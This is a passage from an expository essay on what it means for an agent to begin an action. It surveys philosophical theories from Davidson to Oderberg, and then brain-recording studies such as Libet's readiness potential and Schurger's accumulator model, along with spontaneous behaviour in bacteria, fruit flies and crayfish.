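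On this theory, she begins her action in the sense that its source is internal. She can begin it even if the past determined it, and its earlier causes include the salty lunch that made her thirsty.

However, a belief and a desire can cause the right movement in the wrong way. Davidson himself gave an example in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he has not let go intentionally, and perhaps he has not *done* anything. Davidson said that the causes must work "in the right way", but he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

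Bishop tried to specify how an intention must cause a movement for the movement to count as an action. Roughly, he requires that the movement be sensitive to what the agent intends, and that information about it keep returning to the processes in the agent that control the movement. The climber's trembling fails this test because it would not have adjusted to a different plan. Steward objects with the case of a benevolent intervener who reads a man's intention and moves his body to match it. When information about the movement returns to the man's brain, the intervener reads that too and makes the corrections, so the man need not do anything. She thinks Bishop must therefore require the man *himself* to use the information, which brings back the agent the theory was meant to explain.

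A defender of Davidson could reply that use by the man's own control system, rather than somebody else's, is enough. This deals with the case of the intervener, but it requires a way to tell which systems are the man's own.

### The complaint that the agent disappears

J. David Velleman, in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), complained that in the standard story of action nobody does anything. In that story, desires and beliefs cause an intention, the intention causes a movement, and the person is only the place where these events occur. Yet desires can produce behaviour without the person's full participation, as when someone acts half-heartedly or is carried along by a craving.

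Velleman avoided agent causation by proposing that one motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, plays the agent's part. When the person weighs her thirst against the doctor's orders, this desire adds its force to whichever side has the better reasons. She can step back from her thirst and ask whether to act on it, but she cannot step back in the same way from her concern for reasons, because she would be using that concern to judge. This answer is ingenious, though it fits a thoughtful patient better than a dog or a small child.

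Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, thinks that adding mental states cannot repair the causal theory of action. She gives examples of people who do something intentionally without moving. One woman decides that she shouldn't have a chocolate and doesn't reach for the box. Someone else lets the telephone ring because he doesn't want to talk. The theory requires the woman's desires to cause an event, but no event is her not taking the chocolate. Yet we explain what she did by her reasons, just as we would if she had taken one. Hornsby also imagines a woman who spoils a show to get revenge on its producer. Whether she drugs the leading performer or doesn't turn up, she spoils the show because she wants revenge.

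In these explanations, according to Hornsby, we cite something about a person that makes it understandable that *she* did what she did, rather than reporting that one event inside her caused another. A defender of the standard story could widen it to include desires that prevent events, as when a desire to stay slim keeps an arm from moving. But Hornsby's examples matter to anyone who thinks that beginning an action requires a two-way power, because people exercise that power by refraining as well as by moving.

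Davidson thought his theory already included the agent. To say that a poisoner caused a death is, he thought, a short way of saying that something she did, such as putting poison in a grapefruit, caused it. Alvarez and Hyman reply that he gives no reason to prefer this order of explanation, and that we could just as well say that "her act caused his death" is short for "she killed him by doing something".

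A simpler defence of the event-causal theory is that if a person is made up of her body and her mental life, she may take part in an action through their workings. Similarly, a football team wins when its players score, and describing what the players did doesn't leave out the team. Someone who still thinks the theory leaves out the person presumably believes she is something more than her body and mental life, and needs to argue for that.

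### Frankfurt on guidance

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person is guiding it while it goes on. The theories so far all look at what comes before a movement or at its first moment. Frankfurt thought this was a mistake, because two movements could have exactly the same causes up to the moment they start, even if only one of them is an action.

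A person can guide a movement without doing anything. A driver whose car is coasting downhill may be satisfied with its speed and direction and never touch the controls. The car's movement is still under his guidance because he is ready to step in if it drifts, even though gravity moves the car and he has not begun or sustained its motion. The climber does not guide the loosening of his grip, so Frankfurt can deny that it is an action without examining its causes.

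He thought that animals guide their movements too. A spider walking along is doing something, but not if a boy is moving its legs with strings. Some movements adjust to circumstances without the creature guiding them, as when a mechanism in a person widens her pupils in the dark.

The pupils are a difficulty for Frankfurt's theory, because it also has to distinguish what a creature guides from what a mechanism in it guides. Very quick movements may also be a problem, since the flick of a finger can be over before there is time to correct it, and most people would still call it an action. But Frankfurt seems right that whether a movement is an action does not depend only on how it starts. If an electrode made a woman's hand begin to move towards a glass, and she then took control and picked the glass up, picking it up would be something she did.

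### Dretske on behaviour

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske distinguished movements with internal causes from movements with external ones. When a rat moves its paw, the cause is inside the rat, but when somebody lifts the paw, the cause is outside. Dretske identified behaviour with the whole process of an internal cause producing a movement, not with the movement alone. Behaviour in this sense does not depend on the will, so it includes what plants and simple machines do, as well as a person's coughing.

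The internal cause may itself have an outside cause. Dretske distinguished what triggers a process from what structures it. A fall in temperature triggers a thermostat to switch on the heating, but it has this effect rather than another because an electrician connected the thermostat to the furnace. Likewise, the mouse triggers the mousetrap, and the person who built and set the trap is the structuring cause. So the snap is the trap's own behaviour, even though its trigger is outside.

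He thought that acting for a reason requires more, and that learning can supply it. A bird eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. Later it avoids a similar-looking butterfly of another kind. Something in the bird represents the butterfly as nasty, and this representation now controls what the bird does because of the bird's own experience. In the thermostat, by contrast, the electrician gave an internal state control of the furnace because of what that state indicates.

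On this account, whether a thing begins an action depends on how its internal workings came to control its movements, not on whether it is mind or matter, or whether it is determined. But the bird did not choose the experience that shaped it, so a follower of Reid would say that it does not begin its avoidance, just as the thermostat does not begin the heating.

### Acid, water and salt

Reid thought that only a will could give a thing active power. Alvarez and Hyman think this confuses agency with one special kind of agency. They say an agent is anything that makes things happen. Oxygen rusts iron, and chemists speak properly of cleaning agents. The American philosopher Richard Taylor had argued that acid cannot be an agent because it is never "up to" the acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. They reply that this shows only that the acid cannot choose. It still has the power to dissolve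 zinc and exercises that power when it does. A man who drops zinc into acid is a different kind of agent because he can choose, and choose for reasons, but "cause" means the same thing whether it is applied to him or to the acid.

Alvarez and Hyman also deny that inanimate things are purely passive. A boxer is an agent when he punches and a patient (something acted upon) when he is hit, and most things are likewise both agents and patients. They suggest that matter looks passive when philosophers think about sticks and stones, but much less so when they think about acid, volcanoes or the sun.

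E. J. Lowe, an English philosopher, went further and held that the basic causes are always things rather than events. On this view, it is slightly inaccurate to say that an explosion destroyed a bridge, since a bomb destroyed it by exploding. Agent causation is then no longer a strange exception, because a person raising her arm is one more case of a thing causing something. Oderberg (2025), in *Action, passion, power*, describes how Lowe still set the will apart. Lowe called a power active if nothing needs to trigger it. Salt's power to dissolve is passive, because water has to act on the salt, while a radium atom's power to decay is active. He thought the will was spontaneous in the same way, and that a person wills in the light of reasons without anything causing her to do so.

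On this view, the will and radium are both spontaneous. A spontaneous will therefore need not be contrary to nature, but only reasons distinguish a decision from radioactive decay.

Oderberg rejects Lowe's classification and defends an older distinction, which he takes from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. When water dissolves salt, a single change comes from the water and takes place in the salt, so the water is the agent and the salt is the patient. He holds that an agent, insofar as it acts, does not change. If a piece of wood dents a piece of metal and gets chipped, there are two interactions, since the wood acts on the metal and the metal acts on the wood. By this test, Locke's first billiard ball is an agent when it moves the second, and the second is an agent when it slows the first.

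The same reasoning leads Oderberg to the odd claim that someone pushing a door feels only the door pushing back, never her own power. On his view, she knows that she is pushing because she is aware of what she is doing, not through any feeling of force. He agrees with Hume that she does not feel her own power, but disagrees with him about what she can know.

Oderberg distinguishes acting from starting without a trigger. He thinks we can know without experiment that nothing moves itself from being able to do something to doing it. Something else must act on it, or one part of it must act on another. He applies this even to radioactive decay, where electrical repulsion inside the nucleus overcomes the force that holds it together. He also thinks our goals move the will, though not by pushing it.

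His account of decay explains why unstable nuclei break up, but not why one of them breaks up today, since the same forces were at work in it yesterday. If the usual readings of quantum theory are right, nothing triggered the decay at that moment, and we probably could not know otherwise just by thinking about powers. But his distinction between acting and being acted on does not depend on everything that starts having a trigger.

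The theories differ both in what they require for a beginning and in where they draw the line:

| Theory | What "begin" requires | Where it draws the line |
|---|---|---|
| Reid | Two-way power and undetermined origin | Persons, since other animals follow their strongest impulse |
| Chisholm | Two-way power and undetermined origin | Persons who are responsible for what they do |
| O'Connor | Undetermined origin, with some influence from reasons | Persons |
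| Steward | Two-way power and undetermined origin | Many animals |
| Davidson | Internal source: a belief and a desire | Persons, because he thought that beliefs require language |
| Frankfurt | None of the four readings; the creature must guide the movement | Animals, including spiders |
| Dretske | Internal source | Nowhere for behaviour; animals that learn for acting on reasons |
| Alvarez and Hyman | Only a power to make something happen; a two-way power for choice | All substances are agents, but only some can choose |
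| Lowe | Internal source with no trigger, for active powers | All substances are causes; the will and radium are both spontaneous |
| Oderberg | Acting on something else, always with a trigger | Nowhere between kinds of thing; each interaction has an agent and a patient |

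## Brain recordings before self-initiated movements

Chisholm thought that when someone acts freely, she causes an event in her brain that no earlier event causes. If such events exist, the natural time to look for them is just before a movement that nothing outside the person prompted. In 1965, two German researchers, Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke, recorded brain activity before such movements and found that the brain was active well before the movement began.

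Kornhuber and Deecke asked people to make the same movement many times, at irregular moments they chose themselves. The pauses between movements had to last at least 15 seconds but not much more than 25, according to *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012). Electrodes on the scalp measured voltage throughout. The voltage before a single movement is hard to interpret because so much else is going on in the brain, so Kornhuber and Deecke aligned the recordings to the start of each movement and averaged them. Activity unrelated to the movement is as likely to be high as low at any point, so most of it cancels out.

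The average voltage slowly became more negative, starting a second or more before the movement. This change is called the readiness potential, and individual trials may not show it. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, the voltage goes negative before about two thirds of movements and positive before the other third.

### Libet's clock

The American physiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether people are already aware of deciding to move when the readiness potential begins. Libet (1999) wrote that, on the traditional view of the will, the conscious decision should come before the potential or at its onset, and "command the brain to perform the intended act".

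Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, had students watch a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds. (Haggard's experiments on the perceived time of actions used a similar clock.) After the first revolution, each student flicked her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it, without planning the moment. She then reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on her forearm recorded when the muscle became active. The students moved in series of 40, and five students produced usable results.

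In 20 of the series, the students remembered no planning, and the readiness potential had its typical shape for unplanned movements. On average, it began 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and the reported urge came 192 milliseconds before, a gap of about 340 milliseconds. When the students had planned some of their movements, the gap was about 800 milliseconds. In five other unplanned series, the main rise came later and the gap was only 87 milliseconds. But in all 37 series, the average potential began before the average reported urge.

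Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain "decides" to start an act, or at least to prepare it, before the person is aware of any decision. They thought consciousness could still play a role, because the urge came early enough for the students to cancel the movement, and some students reported urges that they had let pass. They also said their evidence did not rule out that people consciously start acts they deliberate about.

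Most students preferred to call what they timed a "wanting" or an "urge", which sounds more like Locke's uneasiness than his volition. Locke had no theory of what happens in the body before we feel uneasiness, so he could have accepted that a student's brain was active before she felt an urge to move her wrist. The result is a bigger problem for someone who thinks that a voluntary movement starts with a conscious act of will and that nothing in the brain leads up to it.

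### Can people time an urge?

People find it hard to judge where a moving light was when something happened in their mind, and whichever of the two they attend to may seem to come earlier. To test for such errors, Libet and colleagues gave the students faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable times. The students reported the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early on average. If they made the same error with their urges, the urges really came about 150 milliseconds before the movement, and the gap between the start of the brain activity and the urge was larger than it seemed.

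This helps, but the experimenters knew exactly when they had delivered each pulse, whereas their only evidence of when an urge began was the student's report. The urge may also have grown gradually, with no definite first moment.

There are other reasons to doubt the reports. When Libet and colleagues asked the students to time the movement itself, they put it about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active. The students also reported urges about 50 milliseconds earlier in sessions where they had already practised timing their movements. A later study from HSE University in Russia, described in Neuroscience News, also found that the experimental procedure can shift the reported moment of intention. Errors of this size are too small to close a gap of 350 milliseconds, but they make its exact length uncertain.

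*Tuning into the brain* (2025) suggests that the readiness potential may contribute to people's reports of their intentions, and may sometimes even trigger them. If so, a student watching for an urge may notice some of the build-up in her brain and report it as an intention she would not otherwise have had, which means the experiment would partly create the intentions it measures.

Even if the reports are accurate, they may not show an unconscious decision to move. *The performance of mind*, from January 2026, points out that Libet's subjects had consciously decided to flex a finger before the potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. This seems right about the decision to move at some point, but it leaves open what settled the moment, which is the question Broad raised against agent causation.

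### Noise that reaches a threshold

Schurger and colleagues answered this question with a kind of model psychologists already used for decisions based on evidence. In these models, when someone judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, evidence for each answer builds up in her brain until one total reaches a threshold, and then she answers. Libet's students had no evidence about when to move, because their instructions didn't specify a time. Schurger and colleagues proposed that the students' brains used the same mechanism, with random background activity in place of evidence.

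The model has one quantity, x, which represents how close the brain is to starting the movement. In each small step of time, x changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

The person starts to move when x first reaches the threshold.

| Symbol | What it means | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I | Urgency: a constant push towards moving, because the task requires a movement before long | 0.11 |
| k | Leak: how quickly x loses what it has accumulated | 0.5 |
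| ξ | A random number, new at each step, that is as likely to be negative as positive | Usually between −1 and 1 |
| c | The strength of the noise | 0.1 |
| Δt | The length of a step | 0.001 (a thousandth of a second) |
| Threshold | The level at which the movement starts | 0.298 |

Schurger and colleagues fitted the urgency, the leak and the threshold to how long people waited before moving, and chose the other two values in advance. The noise term includes a square root because random ups and downs partly cancel, so over four times as many steps they typically move x only twice as far.

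Without noise, the model would never produce a movement, because x would stay below the threshold of 0.298. Urgency pushes x up from zero, but the leak grows as x does, and the two balance when x is I/k, or 0.22. Noise typically moves x about 0.1 above or below this level, so x eventually reaches the threshold.

In the first step of an imaginary trial, urgency adds 0.00011 to x, while the noise typically adds or subtracts about 0.003. The noise is much larger, but it keeps changing direction, so urgency gradually raises x. After six seconds, x has reached 0.25. The leak is now slightly stronger than the urgency, and a run of negative noise lowers x to 0.10 over the next two seconds. x recovers to 0.21. Then the noise is mostly positive for a while, x reaches the threshold at 10.2 seconds, and the person presses a button about 150 milliseconds later.

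In this trial, the brain came fairly close to starting a movement at six seconds, but x then fell back from the threshold. At nine seconds, nothing had yet committed the brain to moving at 10.2 seconds. But averaging many such trials, lined up at the moment x crosses the threshold, produces a slow rise that looks like a plan being carried out.

Suppose we film a drunk man wandering about on a wide pavement until he happens to step off the kerb. We film a hundred of these walks and line up the films at the moment he steps off. One second before, he is close to the kerb in nearly every film, because he cannot get far in a second. Ten seconds before, he could be almost anywhere. His average position therefore moves steadily towards the road, even though he was never heading for it. We have also left out the times when he came near the kerb and wandered away again.

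The same thing happens to x. Since it changes only a little at each step, it must be near the threshold just before crossing it, but further back it can be at any of its usual levels. When Schurger and colleagues averaged their simulated trials in this way and turned the curve upside down (because the readiness potential is negative), it closely matched the potential they had recorded from 14 people, with an r² of 0.96. This is impressive because they had fitted the model to waiting times, not to the potential.

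Libet and colleagues had considered a model like this and rejected it. They argued that even if a random process has to reach a threshold, something must bias it towards the threshold when the average potential begins, and this would be how the brain unconsciously initiates the act. The accumulator model needs no such event, because the urgency is present from the start of the trial and the later rise in the average comes from aligning the trials by how they ended.

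On this account, the brain commits to moving only when x crosses the threshold. Schurger and colleagues place this about 150 milliseconds before the button press, which is also when their subjects reported feeling the urge. If they are right, no decision has been made yet at the start of the gap Libet found, so the gap does not separate an unconscious decision from a conscious one.

### Interrupting people with a click

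If the background activity is always rising and falling, it should affect people's movements even when they are not about to move of their own accord. Schurger and colleagues tested this by adding unexpected clicks to Libet's task. Thirteen people pressed a button whenever they felt like it, but had to press at once if they heard a click. A person whose activity was close to the threshold when the click came should respond faster.

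The experimenters compared each person's fastest third of responses with the slowest third. In the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative on the fast trials, as the model predicted. People could not foresee the click, so they could not have been preparing for it. They might sometimes have been about to press anyway, so the experimenters asked them to report when this happened and excluded those trials. Fast responses were also no more common late in a trial, so a gradual build-up of expectation does not seem to explain the result.

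Perhaps people were more alert on some trials, and alertness made the voltage more negative. Schurger and colleagues say their study shows that the readiness potential *could* reflect spontaneous activity but does not prove that it does.

Later work has not settled the matter. If the potential comes from ordinary fluctuations, similar rises should often occur when nobody moves. Travers, Khalighinejad, Schurger and Haggard searched brain recordings for such rises, and Discover's *The Ghost of Libet Returns* reports that the results cast doubt on Schurger's theory. Some of the same researchers, including Schurger, also found that the voltage varies less from trial to trial as a self-initiated movement approaches. The accumulator can reproduce this if its noise also shrinks beforehand, but that would mean something more orderly than noise precedes the movement.

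The model has also changed. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaced the independent random numbers with noise that is correlated over time, as real neural noise is. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, stress that the steady input contributes to the decision as well as the fluctuations. Noise hardly matters when the input is strong, as when someone looks at an object in daylight, but it matters a great deal when the input is weak, as in fog. The accumulator can therefore describe a movement due mostly to the urgency of the task or mostly to noise, depending on its parameters.

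In 2025, researchers were still divided between what Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani call "early-decision" and "late-decision" accounts of the readiness potential. Their paper, *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states* (2025), reports that a slow rise emerged by itself in a computer model built to resemble the brain's frontal and temporal areas. This supports the late-decision account, though a simulation can show only that the brain might work this way.

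In the same year, *Probing for intentions* reported an experiment that interrupted people and asked whether they had been preparing to move. Their answers were related to a change in faster brain rhythms but, contrary to earlier reports, not to the readiness potential before the interruption. If this holds up, the early part of the potential is a poor sign of a conscious intention, and it may be no better a sign of an unconscious one.

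### Predicting a choice from the brain

Averaging cannot be the whole explanation if researchers can tell from a single trial what someone is about to do. Itzhak Fried and his colleagues came closer to this in 2011 by recording from individual neurons in 12 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients did a version of Libet's task. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* describes how activity in the medial frontal cortex changed progressively from several hundred milliseconds before the reported urge. When patients chose which hand to move, neurons on the side of the brain opposite that hand increased their firing more. A computer could use the activity of 256 neurons to detect the coming decision on single trials with over 80 per cent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the patients reported it.

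The computer only had to distinguish activity shortly before the urge from activity much earlier in the same trial, and every trial ended with a movement. Its success therefore doesn't show that an observer watching the neurons could have predicted most of the movements. Schurger and colleagues point out that fluctuations rising towards a threshold could be distinguished from earlier activity in the same way. An observer would also have to allow for rises that aren't followed by a movement. Schurger and colleagues suggest that these false alarms may be why engineers have had limited success in using the readiness potential to control machines.

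In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues tried to predict which of two buttons people would press. People in a brain scanner pressed either button whenever they liked and reported when they had decided. Activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex carried information about the choice up to ten seconds before people were aware of it. According to The Psychologist, activity in the supplementary motor area, which is involved in movement, predicted up to five seconds ahead when they would press.

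The lead is much longer than Libet's, but the predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that earlier brain activity is related to the choice, but not that it has already settled the choice. A person might lean slightly towards the left button for ten seconds and still press the one on the right. In a press release from idw, the researchers said they did not know where the final decision is made, or whether people can still reverse a choice that these brain areas have prepared.

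### Choices that matter

Participants in these experiments have no reason to press the left button rather than the right, but people do have reasons for most of the choices they praise or blame each other for. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared the two kinds of choice by showing 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks of trials, participants chose which charity should receive a $1,000 donation. In others, they pressed either key, and both charities would receive $500 regardless.

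The subjects took the real choices seriously. They spent an average of 2.3 seconds on each real choice and 1 second on each arbitrary one. Their real choices matched their earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for their arbitrary choices.

Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary choices, but none that they could reliably distinguish from zero before deliberate ones. The voltage sloped significantly downwards in 14 of the 18 people before arbitrary choices, but in only five before deliberate ones. Since deliberate choices took longer, the researchers also compared the faster deliberate trials with the slower arbitrary ones, and the difference remained. The evidence that the potential was completely absent before deliberate choices was weaker. It was inconclusive in the main analysis, and in another the data were about three times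 as likely if there was no potential as if there was one.

They explained the difference by extending Schurger's model to give each charity its own accumulator. The first accumulator to reach the threshold determines the choice. For an easy deliberate choice, the preferred charity's accumulator has a drift of 0.23 and the other's has 0.06, with noise of 0.08. For an easy arbitrary choice, the drifts are almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise is 0.22. The deliberate choice therefore depends mostly on the person's values, while the arbitrary one depends mostly on noise. If the readiness potential comes from the noise, it should appear only before the arbitrary choice.

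But a larger experiment, which Maoz co-authored, found the opposite. In *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition*, Pech, Caspar and colleagues (2025) had 50 people choose between two options by squeezing a handgrip. Only some choices earned them money. The readiness potential was stronger before the rewarded choices, and the difficulty of these choices made no difference.

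People also squeezed harder for a reward, and Pech and colleagues cite earlier work in which greater effort went with a larger potential, so effort may explain part of their result. They list three studies that found no significant difference. In one, people played a game with or without the goal of saving a whale. In another, people made moral judgements, which some believed courts would use in real trials. The third compared a 192-metre bungee jump with a 1-metre jump, but only two people took part.

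It is too early to say that deliberate choices lack a readiness potential. But the experiments do undermine the idea that findings about flicking a wrist for no reason must also apply to choosing a charity, or to a patient's decision not to drink before an operation. Even if the same potential came before all of these, it might have a different cause in each.

### Beginning in a brain that is never at rest

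In Libet's experiment, the wrist starts from rest while the brain is already active, and this activity rises and falls whether or not the person moves. Aristotle similarly said that some part of a sleeping animal is always in motion before the whole animal gets up. If an agent had to be completely at rest before beginning an action, these recordings would suggest that nobody ever begins one.

They fit much better with the idea that an action has an internal source. No outside signal told the students when to move, and the activity before their movements was in their own brains. Whether a student began the movement, or only her brain did, depends on what we count as the student. Practical Ethics' *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (2008) makes this point about the scanner experiment, asking whether "we" means our conscious selves or the whole of mind, brain and body. If the student is only her conscious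 self, something else may have started her wrist moving. But if she is the whole person, activity in her brain is part of how she moves her wrist, just as digesting lunch is something she does with her stomach. Not everything her brain does is an action of hers, and we cannot tell from the recordings which of its activities are.

Chisholm could also accept much of this, since he did not think a person has to be aware of the brain event she causes. His view does require that no earlier event caused it. Recordings of activity building up beforehand do not rule this out, since activity can precede the brain event without being sufficient for it. But the recordings don't reveal an uncaused event either, and the accumulator model accounts for waiting times fairly well without one.

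Libet's hope for a conscious veto bears on two-way power. Schurger and colleagues compare crossing the threshold to tipping the first domino in a row, where someone can still remove a later domino before the others reach it. A person could then stop a movement that her brain had already started. But Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) found in *There Is No Free Won't* that decisions to hold back also have precursors in the brain. People freely chose whether to press a key quickly or to delay, and their brain activity before the signal to choose predicted which they would do.

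This is a problem for anyone who thinks the veto comes from a conscious will with no brain activity behind it, but not much of one for Locke's account of liberty, which requires only that a person can refrain if she wills to, whatever led her to will it. Whether she could have held back with her brain in exactly the same state is a separate question. Experimenters can't test this directly because they can't restore that state and let her choose again.

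Schurger and colleagues ran their model on a computer, and computers normally produce "random" numbers by a fixed rule. If the rule starts from the same number, the simulated person moves at the same moments every time. Since a determined process can match the data so well, the match cannot show that the noise in real brains, and so the moment of the movement, is undetermined. The noise may come from thousands of small causes that nobody has measured. If some of it does turn out to be undetermined, the luck objection applies to it, because the fact that nothing settled a fluctuation does not mean that the person controlled it.

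The students still had some control, however. Schurger and colleagues suggest that people carry out Libet's task by bringing themselves closer to the threshold and letting a fluctuation take them over it. Similarly, someone who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants has still decided to go out to dinner.

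## Spontaneous behaviour in animals and single cells

Experimenters can ask a student to flick her wrist whenever she feels like it, without an outside cue. Bacteria also change what they are doing when nothing outside them has changed. If that is enough to count as beginning an action, the power to begin is much older than brains, and it would separate living things from lifeless ones rather than minds from bodies.

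### How a bacterium changes direction

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, is about a thousandth of a millimetre across and swims by rotating a few thin, helical filaments. According to Berg's *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (1988), when the motors at the base of the filaments turn anticlockwise, the filaments bundle together and push the cell along a gentle curve, called a run. When motors turn clockwise, the filaments work separately and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off again in a more or less random direction. Runs last about a second on average, and tumbles about a tenth of a second.

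In a uniform fluid, the lengths of the runs are distributed roughly like the lifetimes of polonium nuclei. However long a run has already lasted, it has about a 10 per cent chance of ending in the next tenth of a second. If that were all there was to a tumble, it would be no more an action than radioactive decay is.

A bacterium's chance of tumbling depends on what it senses. When it swims towards a higher concentration of food, its runs get longer, and when it swims away, they stay about the same length. It therefore drifts towards the food without steering. To do this, it compares the present concentration with that of the recent past. Comparing its front with its back would not work, because a moving cell always meets more molecules in front. A higher average concentration over the last second makes the cell more likely to keep running, and a higher average over the three seconds before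 that makes it less likely. If the first average is 11 units and the second is 10, the run lasts longer. If the two averages are equal, whether at 10 or 1,000, the run length does not change.

Brown and Berg tested this in 1974 by using an enzyme to produce an attractant throughout the fluid, so that its concentration rose everywhere. The cells made longer runs in every direction, although no direction was better than any other. This way of navigating is inefficient. Berg reports that simulated cells swimming at 20 micrometres per second moved up a gradient at only 1.7 micrometres per second.

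A protein called CheY carries the signal from the cell's receptors to its motors. According to *Conformational Spread in the Flagellar Motor Switch*, repellents cause CheY to gain a phosphate group, which makes clockwise turning more likely, and attractants cause it to lose one. *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis* treats the motor as a switch that flips at random, at these rates:

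rate of leaving clockwise = ω exp[(g/2)(½ − y)]

rate of leaving anticlockwise = ω exp[−(g/2)(½ − y)]

Here y is the fraction of the motor's binding sites that phosphate-carrying CheY occupies, ω sets how fast the motor can switch, and g sets how strongly it responds to y. When y is ½, the two switching rates are equal and the motor spends half its time turning each way. Suppose g is 20 and some food lowers y to 0.4. The motor then switches from clockwise to anticlockwise at a rate of 2.7ω and back at 0.37ω, so it turns clockwise only 12 per cent of the time. The food makes tumbles less likely without determining when the next one will happen.

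A tumble in uniform fluid has an internal source. Nothing outside triggers it, and *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis* traces the motor's power to protons flowing across the cell's own membrane. The cell does not start from rest, since it was already swimming. Unlike a polonium nucleus, it has something a little like a two-way power, because it can run or tumble in the same fluid, and its recent experience affects which it does. But Locke's two-way power depends on what the agent wills, and there is no reason to think a bacterium wills anything.

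### Flies with nothing to look at

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) studied what fruit flies do when their surroundings give them no reason to do one thing rather than another. They glued each fly to a small copper hook and hung it inside a white, evenly lit cylinder 58 millimetres across. The fly could beat its wings but not go anywhere, and a meter measured how hard it tried to turn. Thirteen flies flew for half an hour each. There were also two comparison groups of 13 flies each, for which the cylinder rotated in response to the fly's attempts to turn. The cylinder had a single black stripe for one group and an even pattern for the other.

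The flies in the blank cylinder kept making sharp turns. This is hard to reconcile with what Maye and colleagues call the "robot hypothesis", which holds that a brain converts each input into a fixed output and any remaining variation is noise. In unchanging surroundings the fixed outputs would not vary, so noise would have to explain all the turns. Maye and colleagues therefore compared the intervals between turns with those that various kinds of noise would produce.

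1. They began with a constant chance of turning at each moment, as with the polonium nucleus. The flies had too many long gaps for this.
2. They then let the chance of turning itself vary at random. This produced enough long gaps, but it did not account for their order. When Maye and colleagues shuffled each fly's gaps, the shuffled sequences no longer had the same mathematical structure as the original, so the timing of a turn depended partly on earlier turns.
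3. A cascade of random processes, each setting the rate of the next, can have this kind of memory. But even the best version they tried had weaker links between distant turns than the flies had.
4. Finally, they used part of each record to predict the rest. Nonlinear models, in which small differences can grow into large ones, predicted the flies' behaviour better than linear models did.

Maye and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a mechanism that generates turns by itself, following unstable, nonlinear rules with some noise added. Their tests make noise alone an unlikely explanation, but they support the initiator mostly by elimination. The researchers had no working model of it. They could tune a simulated agent made of three linked generators to behave like a fly or to show the nonlinear pattern they had found in the flies, but not both at once.

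They also claim that the initiator "falsifies the notion of behavioral determinism", even though they think it is largely deterministic itself. This confuses unpredictability with indeterminism. An unstable system can be impossible to predict in practice, as the weather is a month ahead, and still follow laws that allow only one outcome. The experiment is good evidence that a fly's turns have an internal source, but it provides no evidence that their origin is undetermined.

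Maye and colleagues suggest several uses for the turns a fly makes in an empty white cylinder. Long flights broken up by clusters of turns are a good way to search for scattered food. A female house fly that turned predictably would be easy for a male to catch, since a male can copy her turns within about 30 milliseconds. And an animal that varies its behaviour can find out which of the changes it perceives are its own doing.

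Flies' behaviour also varies when they have something to respond to. In *Collective action or individual choice*, Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021) let flies choose between a bright and a dark arm of a maze. About 70 per cent chose the bright arm and 30 per cent the dark one. They attribute the split partly to lasting differences between flies and partly to spontaneity in each fly. So the same fly can go either way in the same maze, though perhaps not in exactly the same internal state.

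### The crayfish and the flytrap

In *Readiness Discharge for Spontaneous Initiation of Walking in Crayfish* (2010), Katsushi Kagaya and Masakazu Takahata recorded from neurons in the brains of crayfish that sometimes started walking with no apparent prompt. Certain neurons became active more than a second before these walks. When the researchers made a crayfish walk by touching it, those neurons did not become active at the start, but others did.

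The crayfish recordings are a useful addition to the human ones because they compare self-initiated and prompted movements in individual neurons. They suggest that a crayfish has at least two ways of starting the same movement, only one of which needs an outside trigger. But as with the human readiness potential, we also need to know how often the activity that precedes a self-initiated movement occurs without a movement following.

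The Venus flytrap also moves quickly, but only when touched. Its leaf stores elastic energy and snaps shut in roughly a tenth of a second when an insect brushes the trigger hairs twice within about 20 seconds. It works much like a mousetrap, except that a single touch usually isn't enough. A person builds the mousetrap, loads it and wants the mouse, whereas the plant grows its own trap, reopens it and uses the insect's nutrients to grow. Both traps need an outside trigger, so if the plant is closer to being an agent than the mousetrap is, the reason cannot be that it moves without one.

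### Agency as self-maintenance

Some biologists and philosophers think that this difference is what matters. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, propose that a system is an agent only if it meets three conditions:

- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, and does not depend on an observer to do so.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system, and not its surroundings, modulates the exchange between them.
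- *Normativity*: the system acts according to a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet.

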